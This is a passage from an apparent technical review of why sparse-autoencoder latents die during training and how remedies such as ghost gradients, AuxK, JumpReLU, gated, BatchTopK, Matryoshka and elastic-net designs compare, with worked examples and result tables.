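L2 Init would also move dead latents, but towards their own starting weights. With α and β both at 0.01, a dead latent under plain SGD would move halfway back in about 3,500 steps. It would probably revive if it had been alive at the start. If a large offset had killed it before training, returning to those weights would help only if c had since moved towards the mean. The penalty also acts on every live latent. For a latent that fires once per million tokens, it would be the only source of gradient in more than 99% of batches, so it could erase rare features in the same way as a reset based on average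 output.

### Dictionaries carried over to another model

A warm start does occur when someone reuses an SAE on a fine-tuned model, a later checkpoint or a neighbouring layer. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Mistral-7B and on its chat version. The base model's SAE worked almost as well on the chat model, except on tokens with unusually large activations, which made up fewer than 1% of the total. Training it further on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations brought its reconstruction to about the level of an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, with fewer latents active per token.

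That result suggests there was little damage for shrink-and-perturb to undo. But Kissane and colleagues did not report how many latents were dead or test whether the fine-tuned latents were as interpretable as those trained from scratch. Latents that stopped firing may account for part of the lower L0. The extra training covered only half of the 10 million tokens usually used to count dead latents, so a standard count would need more data.

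In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved SAEs between models of different sizes by fitting an affine map between their residual streams. Starting a larger model's SAE from the transferred weights reduced training compute by up to 50%. This result also concerns compute and does not establish how many latents survive the transfer.

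Reusing an SAE does not always work. SAEs did not transfer between the base and chat versions of Gemma v1 2B, whose weights differ by an unusually large amount. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained SAEs on the unembedding of a small language model, the matrix that turns its final activations into scores for the next token. An SAE trained on the last checkpoint failed on early ones. Separate SAEs for each checkpoint could reconstruct the early unembeddings, but they needed many more active latents, and a given latent number did not refer to the same feature in each SAE.

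When two models are close, it makes sense to recentre, train briefly and reset only the latents that stay silent. Adding enough noise to revive dead latents would defeat much of the purpose of reusing an SAE, because researchers often want each latent to keep the same meaning in both models. That is the main benefit of training a series of SAEs that follows a model through training, as *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) does.

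Shrink-and-perturb is more likely to work when the models differ substantially but still share some features, as may be true of Gemma. A fair test would compare it with continued training, targeted resets and training from scratch, using the same number of tokens and a similar L0. The test should count dead latents over at least 10 million fresh tokens and measure how many of the old rare latents still respond to the same inputs. If shrink-and-perturb lowers the dead count only by replacing those latents with new ones, the dictionary has gained nothing from the warm start.

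## Training dead latents with an extra loss

A dead latent has no gradient, so resets and added noise change its weights without one. Another approach is to add a loss term that gives it a gradient. This term measures the mismatch between what the dead latents would output and the part of the activation that the live latents failed to reconstruct. The two best-known versions, ghost gradients and AuxK, differ most in how they treat a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input.

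### Ghost gradients

Anthropic introduced ghost gradients in January 2024 as an improvement on resampling. Every latent that has not fired for 2 million tokens takes part. The target is the residual, r = x − x̂. The program runs the SAE a second time using only the dead latents, with an exponential in place of ReLU:

g = Σ exp(pᵢ) dᵢ

It scales g to half the length of r and adds this term to the loss:

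m ‖r − s g‖², where s = ‖r‖ / (2‖g‖)

The factor m makes the term as large as the ordinary squared error. Training treats s and m as constants, so the gradient with respect to a dead latent's pre-activation is

−2 m s exp(pᵢ) dᵢ · (r − s g)

An exponential has a positive slope everywhere, so even a latent with a very negative pre-activation gets some gradient. Its encoder weights and bias can then change, and its decoder direction turns towards r − s g.

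Anthropic chose half the residual's length so that the loss would tend to fall when the dead latents output more, which would raise their pre-activations. Whether this happens depends on the direction of g. Summed over all the dead latents, the gradient is −m‖r‖²(cos θ − ½), where θ is the angle between g and r, so raising all the pre-activations equally lowers the loss only when θ is below 60°. If the dead latents start with random directions, θ is close to 90° and the loss pushes their pre-activations down overall until the decoder directions have turned towards the residual. The pre-activations of latents that already match the residual well can still rise during this time.

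### The mixed record of ghost gradients

Anthropic first reported that ghost gradients left very few dead latents, often none, and that the SAEs did at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubled the compute. The extra compute could still be worthwhile, because more than half the latents in a very large SAE could die even with resampling.

A month later, Anthropic reported a bug that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so they all received ghost gradients. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. The method had helped a lot on one-layer language models but made little difference on larger ones, and the team did not understand why. In March, Anthropic wrote that several of its earlier improvements no longer gave meaningful gains after bug fixes and other changes. Its notes on ghost gradients now refer readers to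 that update.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found in their replication that ghost gradients did worse than resampling. The extra loss term is as large as the whole reconstruction error even if only one latent in a million is dead. When they multiplied this term by the proportion of dead latents, the method became competitive with resampling, but they saw no compelling reason to switch.

By April 2024, Anthropic used neither method, because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. Its new recipe initialized the encoder as the decoder's transpose, raised the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 5% of training and no longer fixed the length of the decoder directions. The team had used it for SAEs with up to several million latents. Even so, 35% of latents were dead in the 4-million-latent SAE that Templeton and colleagues published the same year.

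Some researchers continued to use ghost gradients. For example, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used them to train ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*.

### AuxK

AuxK, which Gao and colleagues introduced, also trains dead latents on the residual, but adds only about 10% to the compute because it reuses the pre-activations that the SAE has already calculated. For each token, it works as follows:

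1. Find the latents that have not fired in the last 10 million tokens.
2. Keep the k_aux of them with the largest pre-activations. Gao and colleagues set k_aux to a power of two near half the number of components in an activation, such as 512 for GPT-2, which has 768.
3. Use their outputs to reconstruct the residual: r̂ = Σ zᵢ dᵢ.
4. Train on L + α‖r − r̂‖², where α is usually 1/32.

Gao and colleagues also rescale the extra error separately for each token, because the size of the residual changes during training. Leaving that out, the gradients for a selected latent are

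encoder weights: −2α [dᵢ · (r − r̂)] σ′(pᵢ) (x − c)

decoder direction: −2α zᵢ (r − r̂)

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) treats r as a fixed target, so the live latents get no gradient from the extra loss. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, the extra loss directly changes only the selected dead latents and c, but it may still affect the live latents indirectly because every latent's pre-activation depends on c.

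The usual version of AuxK applies a ReLU to the dead latents' pre-activations. A latent with a negative pre-activation then has zero output and zero slope, so neither its decoder nor its encoder weights receive a gradient. AuxK therefore suits TopK SAEs, where a latent can have positive pre-activations and still be dead because other latents outrank it. In a plain ReLU SAE, a latent is dead only if its pre-activation is never positive, so this version of AuxK would give it no gradient.

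### One AuxK step

Take a TopK SAE with k = 2, c = 0 and no encoder biases, and the activation x = (3, 2, 2). Two of its four latents are dead:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder direction | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, live | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 3 |
| 2, live | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| 3, dead | (0, 0.3, 0.4) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 |
| 4, dead | (−0.4, 0, 0.3) | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −0.6 |

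The two selected latents, 1 and 2, reconstruct (3, 2, 0), which leaves the residual r = (0, 0, 2). With k_aux = 2, AuxK selects both dead latents, but the ReLU sets the output of latent 4 to zero. Latent 3 alone gives r̂ = 1.4 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0, 0.84, 1.12). The extra error is ‖r − r̂‖² = 1.48, which adds 1.48/32 to the loss.

The gradient with respect to latent 3's output is −2 × 0.2/32 = −0.0125, so a larger output would lower the loss. One step of plain gradient descent, with a learning rate of 1 to make the change visible, has these effects:

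- The encoder weights become (0.0375, 0.325, 0.425), which raises the pre-activation on x from 1.4 to 1.61.
- The decoder direction, rescaled to length one, becomes about (0, 0.51, 0.86), which is closer to the residual.
- The extra error on x falls from 1.48 to 1.07.

On this input, latent 3's pre-activation is still lower than latent 2's. But on the input (3, 2, 3), it has risen from 1.8 to 2.04, which is higher than latent 2's pre-activation of 2. Latent 3 now fires on that input and the reconstruction error falls from 9 to about 2.5, so the ordinary loss can take over its training.

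Latent 4 has not changed because the ReLU blocks its gradient. Its decoder direction also points partly along the residual, so a positive output would have helped reduce it.

### Results with AuxK

To reduce dead latents, Gao and colleagues used AuxK and initialized the encoder as the decoder's transpose. With both, 7% of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4, compared with up to 90% with neither in tests on GPT-2 with 2 million latents. The models and SAE sizes differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. In the GPT-2 tests with AuxK, the transpose initialization or both, the number of dead latents usually spiked early and then fell over the rest of training. Gao and colleagues did not have the resources to train the 16-million-latent SAE to convergence, so longer training might have lowered the 7%.

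Two later papers compare SAEs with and without the loss more directly:

- *Explanations that Transfer* added it to its SAEs on Gemini embeddings. Out of 9,216 latents, the average number of dead ones fell from 2,713 to 38 at k = 64 and from 1,296 to 184 at k = 128, although the results with the loss varied widely over three runs.
- *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) turned it off for SAEs on three layers of the language model Qwen3-8B. After 50 million tokens, between 61% and 83% of latents were dead, compared with about 0% in the paper's main runs, which used it. The paper also tested a second SAE design that had far fewer dead latents than the standard one on two of the three layers, but only when the loss was off. AuxK can therefore hide differences between designs.

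Gao and colleagues found that results did not depend much on k_aux or α. Adam may explain why α matters little. If a latent has been dead for many thousands of steps, AuxK supplies its only gradient, and Adam rescales that gradient so that the latent's updates are of ordinary size whether α is 1/32 or 1. A small α still limits how much the extra term changes c. The value of α also matters more for latents that died recently, because Adam's running average of their squared gradients is still large.

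AuxK also trains latents that fire rarely but are not dead. A latent that fires once every 10 million tokens often counts as dead, and AuxK then trains it to reduce the current reconstruction error, which may be unrelated to its feature. Gao and colleagues describe this firing rate as, in some sense, a minimum. Their histograms had no separate cluster of very rare latents like the one Bricken and colleagues saw.

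### Reaching latents with negative pre-activations

Some versions of AuxK drop the ReLU and use the raw pre-activations. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) both do this, and *Cross-Layer TopK* also selects dead latents from several layers at once. In the example above, using the raw pre-activations would give latent 4 a gradient of about −0.07, which would raise its pre-activation.

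In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the raw version unstable. In their SAEs on models that process both images and text, the dead latents' reconstruction was 7 to 14 times larger than the residual it was supposed to match, so the extra term dominated the loss. They also considered softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, but it outputs about 0.69 when the pre-activation is zero, and these outputs add up over thousands of latents.

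They settled on a leaky ReLU, which they use only in the extra loss:

z = p if p ≥ 0, and z = 0.01p otherwise

Latent 4 would then get a gradient of about −0.0003. Yao and colleagues confirmed on artificial data that latents with negative pre-activations received a gradient from the leaky version but not from the ReLU version. This doesn't show that such latents recover and learn useful features in a real SAE.

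The raw and leaky versions also have a problem when zᵢ is negative. The decoder gradient contains the factor zᵢ, so a negative value makes training turn the decoder direction away from the missing part of the activation. A latent could lower the extra loss by pointing the wrong way and staying negative, which doesn't help an SAE whose normal outputs are never negative. Adam could make this a problem even with a slope of only 0.01. Ghost gradients avoid it because they use an exponential, which is always positive.

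Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, which uses JumpReLU, has a simpler penalty that involves no residual:

λ_P Σᵢ max(θᵢ − pᵢ, 0) ‖dᵢ‖

Here θᵢ is the latent's threshold and λ_P is 0.000003. Anthropic's printed formula uses the latent's output in place of pᵢ, but the penalty's name and the explanation imply the pre-activation. The penalty applies to every latent that is silent on a token, dead or not. The gradient is −λ_P‖dᵢ‖x for the latent's encoder weights and −λ_P‖dᵢ‖ for its bias, however far below the threshold the latent is. Anthropic found the penalty extremely helpful in reducing dead latents but did not publish an extensive test of it.

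The encoder in this recipe does not subtract c, so the penalty, averaged over the data, pushes a dead latent's weights along the mean activation μ, the direction that best cancels a large negative shift. The penalty should therefore be better than AuxK at reviving latents that start out dead because of the offset, although they may then fire on nearly every input.

The penalty also affects rare latents more than common ones. Between firings, a latent that fires once per thousand tokens accumulates a push of about 0.003‖dᵢ‖ on its bias. For a latent that fires once per million tokens, the push is about 3‖dᵢ‖, which could make it fire on inputs that do not contain its feature. Anthropic keeps λ_P small because the penalty acts on nearly every token.

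| Extra loss | Latents that take part | Target | Gradient when the pre-activation is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost gradients | All dead latents | Residual | Yes, but it shrinks exponentially |
| AuxK with ReLU | Dead latents with the largest pre-activations | Residual | None |
| AuxK with raw pre-activations | The same | Residual | Yes, at full strength |
| Leaky AuxK | The same | Residual | Yes, with a slope of 0.01 |
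| Pre-activation penalty | All latents silent on the token | Latent's own threshold | Yes, constant |

### AuxK when the offset is large

AuxK cannot train latents with negative pre-activations. This matters most when the offset γ is large, because many latents then start out negative on every input. AuxK also does not revive them indirectly by helping c learn the mean faster. Simon and colleagues found that c learned the mean at almost the same speed with and without AuxK, at offsets from 8 to 50.

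AuxK mainly works by preventing collateral death: it gives the outranked latents a gradient that helps keep their pre-activations positive. This worked in simulations up to about γ = 20, but AuxK made no difference at γ = 30. At offsets that large, most of the always-negative latents had been negative from the start.

Latents that start out negative may also explain why AuxK stalled with about 25% of latents dead on the middle layer of ESM3, where γ is about 8. The ReLU formula predicts that 30% of latents start out negative at that offset, which is probably slightly too high for this model. AuxK cannot train these latents, and their share is close to the share that stayed dead. Simon and colleagues did not test whether the two groups were the same latents, but centring left almost none dead.

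On the models with the most dead latents, AuxK left at least 75% of latents dead. At most half of all latents should start out negative on every input, so AuxK must also have failed to revive many that were outranked by other latents or died later.

One simulation at γ = 40 fits this account less well, because AuxK eventually left about as few dead latents as centring did. That took about 800,000 steps, or more than 3 billion tokens. In another simulation at the same offset, with 8,192 latents, AuxK left more than 84% of them dead at every learning rate except the highest. Very long training may sometimes overcome a large offset, but centring takes far less compute and is more reliable.

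Running a sample of activations through an existing SAE and recording each dead latent's largest pre-activation is enough to show whether AuxK can help. AuxK can train the latents if most of these values are positive. If most are negative, the SAE needs centring, new weights or one of the losses that still give a gradient when the pre-activation is negative.

### Extra losses in plasticity research

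Plasticity researchers also add terms to the loss, but these usually apply to the weights or a whole layer. L2 Init, for instance, pulls every weight back towards its starting value. Other terms are meant to keep a layer's outputs from collapsing into a few directions, for example by penalising the gap between the outputs' largest and smallest singular values.

A penalty on the outputs cannot revive a dead ReLU unit, because the penalty's gradient also contains the ReLU's derivative σ′(p), which is zero. A layer can have a high rank even when many of its units are dead. If 65% of the latents in a dictionary of 32,768 died, about 11,500 would remain, more than enough to span all 4,096 dimensions of an activation. A penalty for low rank in the reconstruction could therefore be at its minimum while most of the dictionary was dead. L2 Init does change the weights of dead units, but it only pulls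 them back toward their initial values.

These losses suit networks in which it matters little which units are working. It matters more in an SAE, where the residual gives dead latents a target on every token. A hidden unit in an agent has no such target, because the loss does not specify what any single unit should output. The closest equivalent is the error signal from the next layer, which a leaky slope would let through to the unit. But that signal changes with the agent's task, so a revived unit might learn to correct errors that no longer occur.

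The extra losses from plasticity research are therefore poor substitutes for AuxK when training an SAE. Measures of rank can still help explain why latents die, but a loss meant to revive them has to act on individual latents and give them something useful to learn. Even AuxK only trains them to reduce the residual, which may contain noise as well as features that the dictionary lacks.

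## Changing the activation function or the architecture

AuxK and resampling repair latents that have already died. A different activation function can keep a unit from losing its gradient, and plasticity researchers have found several that work. Most are unsuitable for an SAE because they don't output the exact zeros that make its code sparse.

### Activation functions that preserve plasticity

Concatenated ReLU gives each unit two outputs, ReLU(p) and ReLU(−p). One of them is positive unless p is exactly zero, so the unit can receive a gradient on practically every input. However, this doubles the number of inputs to the next layer.

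A leaky ReLU keeps a single output but multiplies negative pre-activations by a slope s instead of setting them to zero. Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, tested how large s should be. They trained a small image classifier on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, in one version with all the classes mixed together and in another with the classes arriving in stages:

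| Activation function | Accuracy, classes mixed | Accuracy, classes in stages |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 72.1% | 24.4% |
| Leaky ReLU | 72.0% | 28.6% |
| Leaky ReLU with random slopes | 73.7% | 33.0% |
| GELU | 72.5% | 20.9% |
| Tanh | 66.5% | 26.4% |

With a constant slope s, accuracy in the staged version peaked when s was between 0.6 and 0.9, far above the common default of 0.01. As s approached zero, about 45% of units became inactive, meaning they were dead or had negligible output. Accuracy was lower when more units were inactive (correlation −0.51), and inactivity accounts for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy.

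Other results in the same study fit this explanation less well. Tanh beat ReLU in the staged version even though it flattens out on both sides, and GELU did worse than ReLU even though it keeps some slope just below zero. When s rose above 0.9, accuracy fell even though few units were inactive. Accuracy on staged classes also normally depends on remembering earlier classes, so it doesn't measure plasticity alone.

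A leaky unit can keep its gradient and still stop being useful. Nakatsuka and Kubo point out that it behaves like a linear unit if nearly all its pre-activations fall on one side of zero. Their activation function, kunekune, has a curved middle and straight tails with a slope of 1. The curve's width follows the spread of the unit's pre-activations, so the curve still covers many inputs as the weights grow. Kunekune removed the loss of plasticity on Continual ImageNet and reduced it by 70% to 80% on MNIST with shuffled pixels.

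Layer normalisation leaves the activation function alone and changes its input. In a layer of H units whose pre-activations have mean m and standard deviation s, unit j receives p̂ⱼ = (pⱼ − m)/s. Since m and s depend on every unit, changing the pre-activation of a dead unit i changes the input to a live unit j:

∂p̂ⱼ/∂pᵢ = −(1 + p̂ᵢ p̂ⱼ) / (H s)

This is how a dead unit gets the small gradient described earlier. The gradient is even smaller in a wide layer because H is in the denominator.

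### Why a leak ruins a sparse code

If an activation function outputs exactly zero over a range of pre-activations, its slope is also zero over that range. Lillo and Cheney measured this flat range as the share of pre-activations between −100 and 100 at which the slope is below 0.001. They disturbed trained networks by multiplying every pre-activation by a constant for one pass through the data. Networks whose activation functions had a wider flat range more often had units stuck in it afterwards (r = 0.84). An SAE needs a wide flat range, because nearly all its latents should output zero on any one input.

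Suppose an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on activations with 4,096 components, used a leaky ReLU. Training could push every pre-activation below zero, where the SAE would behave as a linear layer. A linear layer that wide can reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the SAE could reach zero error with every latent producing output on every token. The usual L1 penalty would make this worse because it is calculated as a plain sum of the outputs, so negative outputs would lower the loss. Penalising their absolute values would remove that incentive, but the outputs still wouldn't be exactly zero. Kunekune, which has a slope of 1 on the negative side, has the same problem.

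Concatenated ReLU would also make every latent fire on every token, through one output or the other. Adding TopK would restore sparsity by keeping only the latents whose pre-activations are furthest from zero. But when the offset is large, TopK would mostly keep latents with a large positive or negative shift, and these would fire on nearly every token.

With layer normalisation before the activation function, inactive latents still output zero. In a TopK SAE, the same latents fire as before, because layer normalisation subtracts the same mean m from every pre-activation and divides by the same positive standard deviation s. But a dead latent would receive a gradient only through its effect on m and s. That gradient would train it to rescale the outputs of the live latents rather than to detect a feature of its own.

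A leak is safer when it is used only in an extra loss, as in leaky AuxK, because the SAE's normal outputs keep their zeros. The main SAE designs have other ways to train latents where the activation function is flat.

### JumpReLU's surrogate gradient

A JumpReLU latent fires when its pre-activation exceeds a learned threshold θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train JumpReLU SAEs on the squared error plus λ times the number of active latents. Moving θ slightly usually changes neither term, because no pre-activation lies exactly at the threshold. The ordinary gradient for θ is therefore zero.

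The average loss over all the data does change smoothly. Raising θᵢ a little silences latent i on inputs where it was only just firing, which saves λ on each of them but usually makes the reconstruction worse. The derivative weighs the two effects:

∂E[L]/∂θᵢ = (E[Iᵢ | pᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) · fᵢ(θᵢ)

The quantity Iᵢ = 2θᵢ dᵢ · (x − x̂) measures how much the latent helps the reconstruction, and fᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of its pre-activations at the threshold. Training replaces the ordinary gradient with a surrogate gradient, which estimates the derivative with respect to θᵢ from inputs whose pre-activations fall within a small window around θᵢ (0.001 wide in the experiments).

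The surrogate gradient cannot revive a latent whose pre-activations all lie below the window, but the design probably helps prevent deaths. An L1 penalty pushes a latent's activation down every time it fires, whereas this penalty acts only through inputs that put the pre-activation near the threshold, so it has almost no effect on a latent that fires rarely but strongly.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the language model Gemma 2 9B. Few latents fired on less than one token in 10 million, even without resampling or an extra loss. *SynthSAEBench* also had few dead JumpReLU latents, using a much wider window of 1.0. On AlphaFold3 and Evo1, by contrast, Simon and colleagues avoided dead latents only with over ten times as many active latents as intended. One way to control this is to replace the penalty with

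λ (L0 / L0_target − 1)²

which pulls L0 towards a chosen value.

### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split each latent in two. A gate decides whether the latent fires, and a separate magnitude path decides how strongly:

gate: gᵢ = wᵢ · (x − c) + bᵢ

output: zᵢ = ReLU(exp(rᵢ) wᵢ · (x − c) + b′ᵢ) if gᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

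Both paths use the same encoder direction, so each latent needs only two extra parameters, rᵢ and b′ᵢ. The step from closed to open passes no gradient, so the gate needs its own training signal. The loss therefore has three terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ ReLU(gᵢ) + ‖x − x̂(ReLU(g))‖²

The last term trains the gates to reconstruct the activation by themselves, using a frozen copy of the decoder. It increases the compute per training step by up to 50%.

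Gated SAEs solve shrinkage, in which an ordinary L1 penalty with weight λ reduces the output for a feature of strength a to a − λ/2. The gate's value still settles at a − λ/2, but the magnitude path can output the full a.

Gating does much less about dead latents. A feature weaker than λ/2 still gives a gate value of zero, the same cut-off as before. Both loss terms that train the gate apply a ReLU to it, so a gate that is negative on every input gets no gradient. This fits a result in the JumpReLU paper, where Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that Gated SAEs trained with the original loss needed resampling. They found that weighting each gate's penalty by the length of its decoder direction removed that need, but they don't explain why.

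### BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lets tokens share their places. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest activations in the whole batch, so some tokens get more than k latents and others fewer. Suppose k = 2 and a batch has two tokens:

| Token | Pre-activations | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8, 7, 1 | 9, 8 | 9, 8, 7 |
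| B | 3, 2, 1, 0.5 | 3, 2 | 3 |

The third latent on token A now fires and gets a gradient, while the second latent on token B no longer fires. Pooling can therefore help latents that narrowly miss selection on tokens with many strong features. But latents whose features are always weak may stop getting a gradient, because tokens are no longer guaranteed any active latents.

A latent whose pre-activation is always negative stays dead, as with TopK. Simon and colleagues point out that this applies to any design with a ReLU or an equivalent threshold, such as the version of BatchTopK in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* keeps AuxK to prevent dead latents.

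After training, BatchTopK SAEs use one fixed threshold for all latents, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, so that which latents are active on a token doesn't depend on the rest of its batch. A latent whose activations were barely large enough to be kept during training might fall below that threshold, so it makes sense to recount dead latents with the threshold in place.

Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of latents to each reconstruct the activation on their own. *SynthSAEBench* uses four groups: the first 128 latents, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. The loss adds up the four reconstruction errors, which encourages the early latents to learn common, general features.

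The two designs mentioned earlier that gained dead latents on this benchmark when L0 fell to 15 were BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and the Matryoshka SAEs gained the most. Many of these latents still fired occasionally. In a language model they might represent rare features, but here they almost certainly don't, because even the benchmark's rarest features should occur about 500 times in the million samples used for the count. An average sample had 34 active features, so an SAE with an L0 of 15 had to leave out or merge more than half of them. That may explain why training settled on a poor solution.

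Standard AuxK is poorly suited to Matryoshka SAEs because it trains every dead latent on the full dictionary's reconstruction error, which is much smaller than the error of the first 128 latents alone. *SynthSAEBench* therefore computes a separate AuxK loss for each group of latents, using the error of the SAE up to that point. It also scales down a group's loss when few of its latents are dead, much as Google DeepMind did with ghost gradients. These changes reduced the number of dead latents, especially at low L0, but didn't eliminate them.

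Two other designs had no such trouble. SAEs with an L1 penalty had no problem with dead latents as long as the penalty rose gradually over the first third of training. Matching pursuit SAEs never had any. They have no separate encoder, and they choose latents one at a time:

1. Pick the latent whose decoder direction best matches the current residual, which at first is the whole activation.
2. Subtract that latent's contribution from the residual.
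3. Repeat until k selections have been made.

Once a matching pursuit SAE has subtracted a strong latent's contribution from the residual, latents that point in the same direction no longer match the residual well, so other latents can be selected. Matching pursuit SAEs had no dead latents, but they recovered the benchmark's true features poorly, so their dictionaries were not faithful.

### Lowering k gradually

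Researchers in both fields have tried to prevent deaths by starting with many active units and making the code sparse slowly. In *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, Bricken and colleagues explain that with TopK, only the randomly initialised units that happen to lie closest to the data ever win a place. They therefore start with every unit active, so that all of them can move towards the data before competition begins. The number of active units then falls in a straight line:

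k_t = max(k_target, ⌊k_max − t (k_max − k_target)/T⌋)

where t is the number of passes through the data so far and T is the length of the schedule. With 10,000 units, a target of 10 and T = 50, k falls by about 200 on each pass. That is a 2% cut on the first pass, but the last one takes k from 209 to 10, a cut of 95%. This may contribute to the sudden jump in deaths that they saw near the end of the schedule when the learning rate was too low. Lowering k by the same proportion each time, about 13% per pass, would avoid the abrupt ending.

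Their schedule, which starts with a large k, works partly because their weights and inputs are never negative, so every pre-activation is positive and every unit fires at the start. An SAE's weights can be negative. A large starting k would help latents whose pre-activations are positive but too small to make the top k, but latents with negative pre-activations on every input would stay dead, so it cannot replace centring.

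A gradual start also does not change how strongly latents compete at the end of training. In SAEs with 3,072 latents trained on BGE text embeddings, *Explanations that Transfer* found 5.5% of latents dead at k = 64, compared with 1.2% at k = 128 and 1.0% at k = 256.

Schedules that lower L0 during training can also undo other remedies. They let latents drift out of the subspace that Active Subspace Initialization chooses for them. Wang and colleagues found that the method worked on JumpReLU SAEs if L0 was low from the beginning but helped little if L0 started high and fell. This is probably because an SAE with around 2,000 active latents per token, half the number of activation dimensions, has enough to reconstruct even directions that hardly vary.

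Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the latents in the subspace until L0 has fallen to its target. The training program projects the data onto its leading principal components, the columns of V, and trains the SAE on the projected data. It then replaces each low-dimensional encoder vector w with Vw. Since w · Vᵀ(x − μ) = (Vw) · (x − μ), this leaves every pre-activation unchanged. Replacing the decoder vectors in the same way lets training continue in the full space.

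### An elastic-net SAE

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) attributes dead latents to dictionaries with very similar directions. For a fixed dictionary, an L1 penalty defines a best sparse code for each activation, which the encoder has to predict in a single step. If two decoder directions are almost parallel, a small change in the activation can switch the best code from one latent to the other. A simple encoder can't reproduce such abrupt switches, and some latents may end up with negative pre-activations on every input.

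For two active latents whose directions have a cosine of ρ, the sensitivity of the best code grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ). It is 50 times higher at ρ = 0.99 than at ρ = 0.5. To make the code more stable, Chaudhry and colleagues borrow from a statistical method called the adaptive elastic net and use the loss

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σᵢ uᵢ zᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢ zᵢ²

The last term limits the sensitivity by replacing 1 − ρ with 1 − ρ + 2λ₂. On a language model they set λ₂ to 0.0001, which hardly matters unless two latents have nearly identical directions, but they report that a version without this term often collapsed.

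The weights uᵢ depend on each latent's average output aᵢ. On the same language model, leaving out a tiny constant, they were

uᵢ = √(a_ref / aᵢ), limited to between 0.01 and 10

where a_ref is the mean of aᵢ over the most active 5% of latents. One passage in the paper states that highly active latents receive a larger penalty, but under this formula quiet latents do. A latent with a hundredth of the reference output gets a weight of 10, so its feature has to be about ten times as strong to survive. That is a serious drawback for rare features. To keep latents from dying early, training starts with equal weights and phases in the others.

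The table compares this design with TopK. Neither used AuxK, resampling or any other method of reviving dead latents. The synthetic data came from directions with a typical cosine similarity of 0.9.

| Data | Approximate L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 47% | 51% |
| Artificial | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 55% | 67% |
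| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68% | 63% |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 51% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 66% | 47% |

A large offset could also produce the result of the artificial test, which looks like the clearest evidence for the theory. Each direction in the test combines its own random part with a part that all directions share. If the features' strengths are positive, as an SAE's outputs are, the shared part adds up on every input. With 16 active features of equal strength, the shared part has a length of about 15 and the rest about 1.3. That gives an offset of about 12, and the paper's encoder does not subtract a mean.

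When the SAE had 1,024 latents, the same as the number of directions in the artificial data, the TopK version kept only about 24 alive at k = 16 and 36 at k = 32. Almost the same latents must have fired on every input, as Simon and colleagues' formula predicts for a large offset. Centring the data might have kept more latents alive, so we can't conclude from this result that similar directions alone kill latents.

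On real models, the new design usually left fewer latents dead but always explained less variance. On Llama at an L0 of about 32, it had almost four times as many live latents as TopK but explained less than half as much variance. The comparison also provides little evidence about SAEs trained with the usual remedies. With AuxK, Wang and colleagues had very few dead latents on attention outputs from the same Llama model. The tables compare the design only with TopK, so they can't show whether the new terms prevented deaths or whether simply avoiding TopK's competition between latents did.

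## Testing whether the recovered features are faithful

The elastic-net SAE has more live latents and poorer reconstruction, but neither result shows whether its latents match features that the model uses. Several tests give better evidence of this, though a bad dictionary can pass any single one of them.

### Known directions in synthetic data

With synthetic data, researchers choose the true feature directions f₁, …, fₘ themselves and can check a dictionary against them. Simon and colleagues find the decoder direction closest to each true direction and average the cosines:

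match score = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ (fⱼ · dᵢ)

A score of 1 means every true feature has a latent pointing exactly along it. Random latents would also score well above zero. In 50 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the largest of 100 such cosines is typically about 0.35. With 8,192 random directions, the largest is about 0.5. The score also ignores surplus latents, so a dictionary could score 1 and still contain thousands that match no true feature.

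*SynthSAEBench* uses stricter measures. It pairs each latent with a different true feature before averaging, so two copies of a latent cannot both count as matches for the same feature. It also reports the share of latents that have a best match of their own. It then treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, and the F1 score combines the two.

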